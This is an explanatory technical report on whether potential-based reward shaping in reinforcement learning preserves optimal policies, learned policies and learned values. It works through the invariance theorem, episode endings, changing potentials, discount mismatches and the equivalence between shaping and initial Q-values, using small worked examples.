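# Whether policy-invariant reward shaping leaves an agent's learned values unchanged

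## What is reward shaping, and what could "unchanged values" mean?

Reward shaping means giving a reinforcement-learning agent extra rewards during training so that it learns a task faster. These rewards mark progress towards a goal that the agent would otherwise reach too rarely to learn from. Poorly chosen ones can teach the agent a different task from the one its designer intended. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form of extra reward, potential-based shaping, never changes which ways of behaving are best.

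Policy-invariant shaping preserves which behaviour is best, which depends on the task and its rewards. This doesn't by itself show that a shaped agent ends up with the same aims as an unshaped one, because an agent's aims depend on what training did to it. Shard theory, which holds that the reinforcement an agent actually receives builds its values piece by piece, gives one reason to expect their aims to differ.

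### How a reinforcement learner works

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans in an office, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each moment the robot is in some state, which in this simplified example is only whether its charge is high or low. It picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. It then receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward is 1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 most of the time. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, for example "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". In larger systems the policy is usually a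 neural network.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor gamma (γ) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can on the next step counts for 1, a can on the step after that for 0.9, and a can ten steps away for about 0.39. A policy is optimal if its expected return from every starting state is at least as high as that of any other policy, and there can be several optimal policies.

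Most learning algorithms work in one of two ways, or mix them. Temporal-difference learning relies on a critic, the part of the system that estimates the value function, meaning the return to expect from each state. After every step the algorithm compares the critic's old estimate with a slightly better-informed one: the reward that just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The gap is the temporal-difference error,

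δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, V(s) the estimate for the old state and V(s′) the estimate for the new one. The algorithm then moves the old estimate a small fraction of the way towards closing the gap. Say the critic puts 5 on a high charge and 4 on a low one. The robot searches, finds a can, and runs its battery down to low in the process. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −0.4, so the estimate for a high charge goes down, even though the robot got a reward. Algorithms such as Sarsa and Q-learning keep a separate estimate for each action in each state, and mostly take whichever action has the highest one.

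Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network gives each action a probability, the agent acts, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Many versions also use a critic and scale each update by the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the critic predicted. The reward changes the agent only through these updates, and an update can make a rewarded action less likely. Estimated from that single step, the advantage of searching was −0.4, so the robot becomes slightly less likely to search even though it just found a can.

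The word "value" has two meanings here. A value function is a forecast of reward, and *Introduction*, the textbook's first chapter, treats values in this sense as secondary to the rewards themselves. An agent's learned values are lasting influences on its choices, and they show in what it pursues when things that occurred together in training no longer do. For example, a controller that has spent its whole training keeping a factory machine cool might go on doing so in a plant where heat does no harm and brings no penalty. It would then be fair to say that it had come to value a cool machine, and nobody could have learned this from the accuracy of its forecasts in the first plant. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), a popular article in Danish, took a different and common view, which may be right, that an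 agent running a factory machine is indifferent to temperature itself and that temperature matters to it only because overheating has brought punishment before.

### Why designers add rewards, and the bicycle case

In many tasks the natural reward is sparse, so an agent may wander for a long time without receiving any. According to Sutton and Barto, Marvin Minsky named this the "plateau problem" in 1961. Animal trainers face the same difficulty. The psychologist B. F. Skinner got a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement toward it. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues use this example to illustrate "shaping" in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, and trace the term back at least to Skinner's work of 1938. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers by giving it a treat first for going into the closet, later for going near the slippers,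 and later still for picking them up. The trainer keeps changing what earns a treat as the dog improves. Parr doubts that this constant adjustment is practical with robots, and designers who use reward shaping often just add a bonus to the reward function and leave it unchanged.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if doing so loses the game.

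The best-known case of such a bonus going wrong involves a simulated bicycle. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm first trained an agent to keep the bicycle upright. The agent sensed the bicycle's tilt, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast both were changing. It could twist the handlebars or lean, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling. That was enough because a beginner falls constantly. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven metres. Randløv reported that an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds after about 500 falls on average.

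Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, went on to study the harder task of balancing and also riding to a goal. An agent that can barely balance will hardly ever reach a distant goal by luck, so in their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

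This was not a failure of learning. On one part of each circle the bicycle got nearer to the goal and the agent collected the bonus; on the rest it got further away and paid nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm themselves noted that their reward function actually rewarded circling. (Retellings vary. Parr has the agent circling because of a bonus for balancing, which is not what the two researchers reported.)

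Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with a short row of states with a goal at one end. Each ordinary move earns a reward of −1, the final move into the goal earns 100, and a designer trying to help the agent adds 3 for every move toward the goal. Without the bonus, a step forward and a step back total −2. With it, they total +1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever can collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back returns the total to −2.

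Potential-based shaping generalizes this repair. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward on every step. Apart from discounting, the agent gains reward when it moves to a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back down. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lack this form.

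Harutyunyan and colleagues recreated the bicycle trap on a 20-by-20 grid, with a reward only in the far corner and a bonus for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the raw bonus got worse at the real task as training went on, because it had found a loop that kept collecting the bonus. When they converted the same bonus into potential-based form, the agent learned faster than one without any bonus. A raw bonus did less damage on their second task, balancing a pole on a cart, where the goal is to keep going as long as possible and an endless loop can help.

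In the bicycle and grid examples, the bonus changed which policy was optimal, so the better the agent learned, the worse it did at the intended task. Potential-based shaping prevents this change. What can still differ depends on what "unchanged" is meant to cover.

### Three readings of "unchanged"

Potential-based shaping changes the value function. Klassen shows that it lowers the expected return from each state by exactly that state's potential, whatever policy the agent follows. The change in value therefore doesn't indicate a change in what the agent pursues.

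A more useful reading of "unchanged values" is that the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus. Whether this is true depends only on the task and its rewards, so for a small enough task one could check it by hand without training an agent.

"Unchanged values" might instead mean that training produces the same policy. Whether it does depends heavily on how the agent explores, where its estimates start, and when the designer stops training. Agents rarely learn an optimal policy on tasks of practical interest, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

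Agents with the same reward function can learn different policies. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. One agent uses Q-learning and another uses Sarsa, and both explore by picking a random action one time in ten. The Q-learning agent learns the shortest route, along the edge, and a random move occasionally takes it over the cliff. Sarsa's estimates take those random moves into account, so the Sarsa agent learns a longer route further from the edge. Both would converge on the edge route if the random moves gradually died out. The rewards and the optimal policy are the same for both agents. With shaping, the learner stays the same and the reward function changes, but the learned policy can still differ from the optimal one.

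In the sense closest to what people usually mean by values, two agents have the same values if they pursue the same things in situations that did not occur in training. Training can leave behaviour in those situations undetermined. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played with exceptional skill, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says it may make bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, because those positions never come up in games against experts. This example concerns competence rather than aims, but the same reasoning applies to aims, because no update corrected the agent's behaviour in situations that never occurred in training.

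A small example shows how the readings differ. A robot starts in a lobby from which two corridors of equal length lead to a kitchen. It cannot turn back, it receives a reward of 1 on reaching the kitchen, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The left corridor has a bare floor and the right one has a green carpet. The designer gives the carpeted corridor a potential of 1 and every other place a potential of 0. The robot now receives 1 for entering the carpeted corridor and loses 1 when it leaves for the kitchen, which cancels the reward for arriving. The total reward is still 1 on either route, so both remain optimal.

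Two robots learn by temporal-difference learning, one with the bonus and one without. Both start with every estimate at zero, always take the action with the highest estimate, and toss a coin when there is a tie. The unshaped robot is equally likely to settle on either corridor. The shaped robot gets a positive temporal-difference error the first time it steps onto the carpet, and from then on it always takes that corridor. It can settle on the bare floor only by choosing it on both of its first two trips, so it ends up on the carpet three times out of four. The bonus therefore changes how likely the robot is to learn each optimal policy, even though the optimal policies are the same. These robots stop exploring as soon as one corridor has a higher estimate; if they kept exploring at random for long enough, each would come to rate the two corridors equally.

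Suppose also that the robots steer by camera, and that one has learned something like "follow the green carpet" and the other "follow the bare floor". In a new building where the carpet leads to a broom cupboard and the bare floor leads to the kitchen, they will go to different places. This is consistent with the theorem, because both rules were optimal in the first building under both reward functions.

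The example doesn't show whether a real network would learn to follow the carpet. Two robots that had both learned to look for the kitchen might take different corridors in training and still head for the same place afterwards. Two robots that always took the carpeted corridor in training could also go different ways in the new building, if one had learned to follow the carpet and the other to turn right.

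The theorem covers only whether the optimal policies stay the same. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes the paper's subject as when changes to a reward function "preserve the optimal policy". Showing that an agent learns the same policy also requires an argument about a particular learning algorithm and how long it runs. Showing that the agent would pursue the same things in a new building requires evidence about how the trained network generalizes.

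## What does the invariance theorem prove, and what does it assume?

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell compares two versions of a task that have the same states, actions, discount factor γ and transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action). Only the rewards differ. One version gives the task reward, and the other adds a bonus to it on every step. If the bonus is potential-based, meaning it equals γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) for some function Φ that assigns a number to each state, both versions have exactly the same optimal policies. This holds for any Φ the designer chooses, even one that rates the worst states highest.

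### The proof, with an example

The proof needs little more than addition. Take any path through the environment, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, ending at s_T. The return discounts the bonus on each step like any other reward, so the bonuses along the path add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on arriving at s₁ and loses the same γΦ(s₁) on leaving it. Every later state cancels in the same way until the path ends. What remains of this "telescoping" sum is

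γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

On an endless path, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, and no policy can affect where the agent starts. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal.

Consider an agent that starts at A and can reach a goal G by a short route, A→B→G, or a long one, A→D→E→G. Reaching G earns 1, nothing else earns anything, and γ is 0.9. The short route has a return of 0.9 and the long route 0.81. Now a designer with a mistaken idea of the map gives D and E a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. The bonus is zero all along the short route. On the long route the rewards become:

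| Step | Task reward | Bonus | Total | Weight in the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→D | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| D→E | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| E→G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0.81 |

The shaped return is 0.9 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.81, the same as before. The first step towards D adds a bonus of 0.9, and the later steps subtract 0.1 and 1, which cancel the bonus after discounting. Staying at D wouldn't help either, if the environment allowed it, because the agent would lose 0.1 on every further step, and those discounted losses also add up to 0.9. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes the general point in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can still give a positive bonus, but no policy can make a net gain from these bonuses by looping.

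The cancellation works on every path, so it applies to bad policies as well as good ones. The long route is 0.09 worse than the short one with or without the bonus. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, by exactly the same margin. The ranking of actions within each state also stays the same.

### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

The converse of the theorem is that for any bonus that lacks the potential-based form, there is some environment, with some task reward, in which the bonus changes which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues write more loosely that any transformation other than potential-based shaping "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made", apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, which is always harmless. A bonus without the potential-based form may still do no harm in the designer's own environment.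 Bahrpeyma complains that readers sometimes take the converse to mean that every useful bonus must be potential-based.

In the two-route example, suppose the designer adds 0.05 for stepping onto D and never takes it back. The long route now returns 0.86, still less than 0.9, so the short route remains optimal. But if reaching G earned 0.5 instead of 1, the short route would return 0.45 and the long route 0.405 + 0.05 = 0.455, so the same bonus would make the long route optimal. The potential-based bonus would not change which route is optimal in either case, or for any other task reward or map, because the telescoping sum doesn't depend on them.

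Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show what sets potential-based bonuses apart. They compare shaping to a force such as gravity, where the work done in moving an object depends on the end points and not on the route. Suppose a bonus F pays the same discounted total along every endless path from a given state s, and call that total −Φ(s). The total from s is the bonus on the next step plus γ times the total from the state after it, so

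−Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′),

which rearranges to F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Any bonus without this form must therefore pay different totals along two paths from the same state. If those paths part and never cross again, it is easy to build a case where the bonus does harm. Let the agent choose between them at the fork, and set the task reward so that it favours the less-paid path by a little less than the difference in bonus. The bonus then reverses the choice.

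This also gives designers a quick way to detect an unsafe bonus. Two two-step trips with the same start and end must give the same total discounted bonus. The raw bonus that Harutyunyan and colleagues used on their grid, for every move right or down, fails this test. Moving right and then left gives the bonus immediately, while moving left and then right ends in the same square but gives it one step later, when it is discounted more.

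Under the original converse, potential-based shaping is the only safe choice when the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so that any action might lead from any state to any other, even from one corner of a grid to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds when the designer knows that many transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two next states that remain possible. A designer who knows that the task is a grid but not where the walls are is roughly in this position. For a single, fully known task, more reward changes are safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all those that preserve the task's optimal policies.

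### Where episodes stop

The proof removes the term γ^T Φ(s_T) by letting the path run forever. But training episodes end at a goal, a crash or a time limit, so the discounted potential of the last state stays in the return. The agent's actions help determine that state.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward but a potential of 1,000. Starting from a state with zero potential, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first goal and 1,000γ for entering the second. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, it does better by entering the goal with no reward. The bonus has the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), so a designer could follow the formula and still change which goal is optimal.

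The remedy is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends, which subtracts on the last step whatever potential the agent has built up. In the example, the agent then gets 0 for the worthless goal and 100 for the good one. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the bonus on the final step instead, but explains that this fails because the same imbalance can arise between the states just before the goals. Bahrpeyma lists the zero-potential condition as a later addition to the 1999 theorem.

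A single goal can cause trouble too. Give G a potential of −2 in the two-route example and end the episode on arrival. The leftover term is now −1.62 on the short route and −1.458 on the long one, because the penalty for arriving shrinks the later it comes. The totals are −0.72 and −0.648, so the long route wins. The theorem itself isn't at fault. In its own setting the agent would stay at G forever and receive a bonus of (γ − 1) × (−2) = 0.2 on every step, which would make up for the penalty exactly. By stopping the episode the designer cuts off those payments. (Without discounting, delay makes no difference, and Grześ shows that any potential shared by all the goals is then harmless.)

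Time limits raise the same problem less obviously, since an episode can stop in a state that is not a goal. Suppose D and E each have a potential of 2 and every episode stops after two steps. An agent on the long route is cut off at E before reaching G, yet its shaped return is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, compared with 0.9 for the short route. Grześ's rule sets E's potential to zero when the episode stops there but leaves it at 2 when the agent passes through. The agent then gains 1.8 on entering D and loses 2 on the next step, which is discounted to 1.8, so its total bonus is zero.

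A designer can sometimes ignore the problem. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that in tasks with a goal to reach, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach it within the time limit. Each of those policies is at the goal when the limit arrives, so the leftover term is the same for all of them. (This counts the bonus right up to the limit, with the agent waiting at the goal.) For other tasks they give a sufficient length for the episode. The limit must exceed the logarithm, to base γ, of

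(gap between the best and second-best policy) ÷ (largest potential + largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)).

In the two-route example, this is 0.09 ÷ 11, and the limit is 46 steps for a task that takes two or three. The formula gives a conservative limit, which rises as the two best policies get closer in value. Setting the last potential to zero is usually simpler.

### Potentials that change during training

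The 1999 theorem assumes that Φ is fixed before training begins, but many designers would rather revise it as they, or the learning system, find out more about the task. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that an agent can settle on a policy while its rewards are still changing, which some researchers had believed impossible. The potentials can keep changing forever, as long as each bonus uses the potential a state had when the agent arrived there. The agent then loses on leaving a state what it gained on arriving, so the sum telescopes as before.

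They tested this in a maze where the best route took 41 steps. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. It used Q-learning and explored less and less over the first 500 of 1,000 episodes. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal, so shaping tended to reward moving away from it. Over 100 repetitions, the shaped agents learned the 41-step route in both conditions. They took longer to learn it than agents without shaping, as one would expect when the potentials are meaningless or misleading.

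The result depends on when the two potentials in a bonus are evaluated. Suppose D has a potential of 1 when the agent arrives, and the designer lowers the potentials of D and E to 0 before the agent leaves. If the next bonus uses the new potential for D, the agent keeps its 0.9 and the long route returns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Algorithms that learn again from stored experiences can make this mistake. Bahrpeyma warns against recomputing one half of a stored bonus with the current potential while leaving the other half unchanged. Recomputing both halves is sound for that version of the potential, although the learner then faces a series of slightly different tasks. Bahrpeyma also cautions that when the potential depends on the learner's parameters, a proof about the combined system of learner and environment doesn't automatically apply to the original task.

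A potential that depends on the action as well as the state is riskier. The leftover term is then the potential of the first state and action, and because the agent chooses that action, the term can favour one choice over another. Harutyunyan and colleagues used a changing potential of this kind to convert arbitrary bonuses, with good results on their grid. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy. Their alternative shrinks the bonus to zero during training, so the agent ends up learning from the task reward alone.

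### New environments, and a different discount factor

None of the algebra depends on how the environment responds to actions. Jenner and colleagues state that the optimal policies are the same with and without shaping under any transition probabilities and from any starting state. Suppose that, after training, an agent chose its actions to maximize the shaped return, with the same γ and with episode endings handled properly. If someone then added walls, opened shortcuts or moved the starting point, the agent's best policies would still be those of an agent that maximized the task reward alone. Even someone who observed optimal behaviour perfectly could not tell from it which of the two rewards an agent was maximizing.

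In the two-route example, if the passage from B to G were closed, both agents would take the longer route. If G no longer gave any reward, the shaped return from A would be zero on every route, so the shaped agent would have no reason to visit D, despite the 0.9 it would receive on entering. So if shaping changes what an agent pursues, it can't simply be because the agent learned to maximize its shaped return exactly as defined in training.

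This conclusion requires the agent's discount factor to match the one in the bonus, as Devlin and Kudenko point out. The designer can ensure this during training. It is less clear why an agent that had somehow adopted the shaped reward as its own goal would also discount the future at the rate its training algorithm used. The derivation below is original to this report, not a published theorem.

Let the agent discount at γ′ while the bonus still contains γ. Its return is the sum over all steps t, starting from 0, of

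γ′^t [r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)],

where r_t is the task reward. Split γΦ(s_{t+1}) into γ′Φ(s_{t+1}) and (γ − γ′)Φ(s_{t+1}). The γ′ part cancels against the potentials the agent loses on departure, just as in the original proof. With the final potential at zero, only the constant −Φ(s₀) is left of it. The other part doesn't cancel, and it adds up to

(γ − γ′)[Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …],

or (γ − γ′)Σγ′^(t−1)Φ(s_t), summed from t = 1. This total depends on which states the agent passes through, so it can change which policy is best. When γ′ is smaller than γ, it works like a wage for being in states with a high potential, and when γ′ is larger it works like a charge.

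At γ′ = 0.5 the short route is worth 0.5. The long route is worth 0.85, with 0.25 from the task reward and 0.4 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.6 from the leftover term, so the agent now prefers it. Impatience alone would strengthen the preference for the short route, which is worth 0.5 against 0.25 under the task reward alone. In this example the preference flips for every γ′ below 9/11, or about 0.82. Staying at D forever, which was worth nothing to an agent with the matching discount factor, is now worth 0.8, also more than the short route.

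A common programming mistake has the same effect. If the designer leaves γ out of the bonus and computes it as Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), the bonus uses a discount factor of 1 while the agent uses 0.9. The leftover on the long route is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, which raises its return from 0.81 to 1, above that of the short route.

In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) add the same quantity on purpose. They lower the discount factor to make a task easier to learn, and add to the reward (γ − γ′) times a guess at the long-term return of each state the agent enters. The guess replaces the distant rewards that the agent now largely ignores, so its quality matters. In a chain of ten states, a good guess led to the optimal policy even when the discount factor was half its original value or less, while a bad guess failed to do so at half. Their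 method raises the discount factor again as training proceeds, which removes the influence of the guess. No comparable step would correct an agent that had adopted as its goal a reward shaped with the wrong discount factor.

The calculation shows that "the agent pursues the shaped reward" is too vague to settle whether shaping makes a difference. If the agent discounts future reward by the same γ used in the shaping bonus, the bonus has no effect on the best policy in any environment, but with a different factor the agent may treat high-potential states as worth visiting for their own sake. The calculation doesn't show that any trained network has such a goal.

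### What the theorem leaves open

As the carpeted and bare corridors showed, shaping can change which of several optimal policies an agent learns. When several agents learn together, it can similarly change which Nash equilibrium they reach. The guarantee covers only the set of these equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko tested a game in which two agents could play safe for 5, or try to coordinate for 10 and risk losing 10. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in fewer than one run in ten. With random potentials, they did so more often, even though the bonus carried no information about the game. They never settled on the losing outcome, which was not an equilibrium. Shaping therefore changed the usual result of training without violating the guarantee.

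Agents can also settle on policies that are not optimal. Suppose two Q-learning agents, one with the bonus and one without, learn the two-route example. Like the robots in the corridors, they start with all their Q-values at zero and never explore. The bonus draws the shaped agent to D, so it settles on the short route only one time in four.

The unshaped agent learns nothing until it reaches G, and each later trip updates the value of a state one step further back. The two choices at A look equally good until the agent has made two trips through B or three through D and E. Because the short route needs fewer trips, the agent settles on it 11 times in 16. Both agents would find the short route if they kept exploring. Without exploration, a bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged makes the agent much more likely to learn a suboptimal policy.

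The theorem also doesn't show that shaping will speed up learning. That requires results about particular learners. For example, Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learners, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to choosing the initial Q-values.

Another gap is that the theorem covers which actions are optimal in states the agent never visits, but not whether the agent would take them. An agent that always takes the short route collects the best possible return however its network would act if placed at E.

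## When do shaped and unshaped agents receive the same updates?

Two agents can receive different rewards on every step and still learn exactly the same things if the difference cancels before it affects the update. With potential-based shaping, the difference often cancels, but how completely depends on the learning algorithm and the agent's initial estimates.

### Learners that keep a table

Wiewiora compares two Q-learning agents that store their Q-values in a table. The first receives the task reward plus the shaping bonus, and its Q-values start at Q₀(s, a). The second receives only the task reward, but its Q-values start at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), where Φ is the shaping potential. If both agents learn from the same experiences, they make the same updates throughout training.

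The proof is by induction. Before training, neither agent has changed any entry, so the changes match. Suppose they still match after some number of steps, and write ΔQ(s, a) for the total change in an entry so far. The agent now takes action a in state s, receives the task reward r and arrives in s′. For the shaped agent, the temporal-difference error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a),

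where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The unshaped agent doesn't receive the two potentials as reward, but they are already in its entries:

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a).

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can be moved outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both agents scale the error by the same learning rate, so their changes still match after this step.

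However, agents choose their own actions, and different choices would soon lead to different experiences. In each state s, the second agent's entries are all higher than the first's by Φ(s). The two agents therefore behave alike if adding a constant to every entry in a state doesn't change how they choose actions. This is true of most common rules, such as always taking the action with the highest entry, or taking it except when acting at random some fixed fraction of the time (ε-greedy exploration). It is also true of a softmax rule, which gives each action a probability that depends on the differences between entries. Under any of these rules, the two agents have the same chance of taking each action at every step, so any given training run is as likely for one agent as for the other.

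*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this match "unrealistically strict", since they include learning from the same sequence of samples. That requirement hardly restricts agents that use a table and one of these rules, because both agents generate their samples with the same probabilities. The conditions become strict when a network replaces the table.

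In the two-route example, D and E have a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0. These are the errors on an agent's first trip along the long route:

| Agent | Rewards on A→D, D→E, E→G | Temporal-difference errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped, entries start at 0 | 0.9, −0.1, 0 | 0.9, −0.1, 0 |
| Unshaped, entries start at Φ | 0, 0, 1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0 |
| Unshaped, entries start at 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
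| Shaped, entries start at −Φ | 0.9, −0.1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The unshaped agent that starts at Φ begins with an estimated return of 1 from D. Stepping onto D therefore gives it an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, even though it receives no reward there. At G it receives a reward of 1, which matches its estimate, so the error is zero. The ordinary unshaped agent starts with estimates of zero, so its only error on the first trip comes at G. By the same theorem, a shaped agent whose entries start at −Φ learns exactly like an ordinary unshaped one, which gives the last row. Both pairs continue to match on later trips. With a learning rate of 0.5, the errors on a second trip are 0.405, −0.05 and 0 for the first two agents, and 0, 0.45 and 0.5 for the other two.

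An agent that receives the bonus and never explores settles on the short route only one time in four. By Wiewiora's theorem, so does the same agent without the bonus if its entries start at Φ. An optimistic first guess about D is therefore enough to draw the agent towards it, even with no reward for going there.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* infers that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged, which is true relative to an unshaped agent whose initial values are Φ. Most experiments instead compare a shaped agent with an unshaped one that starts from the same initial values, and those two agents get different errors from the first step.

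### Why the starting level matters

Shaping acts like a choice of initial values, so its usefulness depends on the values already in the table. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. Even with an ideal potential, the true optimal value of each state, agents whose entries started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at zero converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, because an untried action looked as good as one they knew to be optimal. Starting a hundredth away from zero removed this delay.

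Adding the same constant to the potential of every state except the goal can therefore change learning without changing the designer's ranking of those states. Müller and Kudenko recommend choosing this constant to suit the initial values and the task reward. In the two-route example, adding 1 to the potentials of A, B, D and E while leaving G at 0 makes the shaped agent learn like an unshaped one that starts with estimates of 1 at A and B and 2 at D and E. These estimates are all at least as high as the true values. Without any exploration, the agent always ends up on the short route. It may begin with the long route, but if it continues, its estimate for that route falls towards 0.81, while its estimate for the short route never drops below 0.9. The constant raises the agent's chance of finding the optimal policy from 25% to 100%, even though it doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

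Wiewiora warns more generally that if the initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. In a deterministic environment with optimistic initial values, the time is only polynomial. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) likewise attributes the practical success of shaping with ε-greedy agents to optimistic or pessimistic initial values, and argues that shaping doesn't affect the efficiency of the exploration itself.

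The equivalence also covers Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, including versions with eligibility traces, which pass part of each error back to recently visited states. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) proves it for soft Q-learning, which rewards an agent for varying its choices. Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum in the error with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Adding a constant to every action's value adds the same constant to that logarithm, so the potentials cancel as before.

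### Learners that wait for the complete return

Some policy-gradient algorithms have no critic. They wait until the episode ends, then make each action the agent took more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note what shaping does to that return. The bonuses telescope from any state onwards, just as they do from the start of the episode, so shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the return that follows state s. (The potential of the final state has to be zero.)

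On the long route, the return from A is therefore 0.81 with or without shaping, because A has a potential of 0. The reward of 0.9 for stepping onto D does not affect the update to the choice at A, because the later bonuses cancel it before the algorithm computes that update. Likewise, if the robots in the lobby learned from complete returns instead of temporal-difference errors, the bonus would give neither corridor an advantage, because the lobby's potential is also 0.

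When the potential of a state isn't zero, shaping subtracts the same number from the return whichever action the agent took there. This changes individual updates but leaves the average update alone. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. Weighted by how often the agent takes each action, these changes cancel:

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0,

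where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's parameters. A number subtracted from the return in this way is known as a baseline. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use this argument to prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the expected policy-gradient update, although it can change the variance.

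Suppose an agent at A takes each route half the time, and a single parameter controls its preference, with higher values favouring the short route. The direction that makes the chosen route more likely is +0.5 for the short route and −0.5 for the long one. For three different potentials at A, the updates are:

| Φ(A) | Update after the short route | Update after the long route | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
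| 0 | +0.45 | −0.405 | +0.0225 |
| 0.855 | +0.0225 | +0.0225 | +0.0225 |
| 2 | −0.55 | +0.595 | +0.0225 |

On average, all three agents move towards the short route at the same rate. The potential of 0.855 equals the agent's average return from A and removes all the noise. With a potential of 2, every shaped return from A is negative, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat whichever route it takes. Agents with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(A) = 2 could make an identical first trip along the short route and receive updates in opposite directions. The average is a good guide to where the agents end up only if they receive many small updates.

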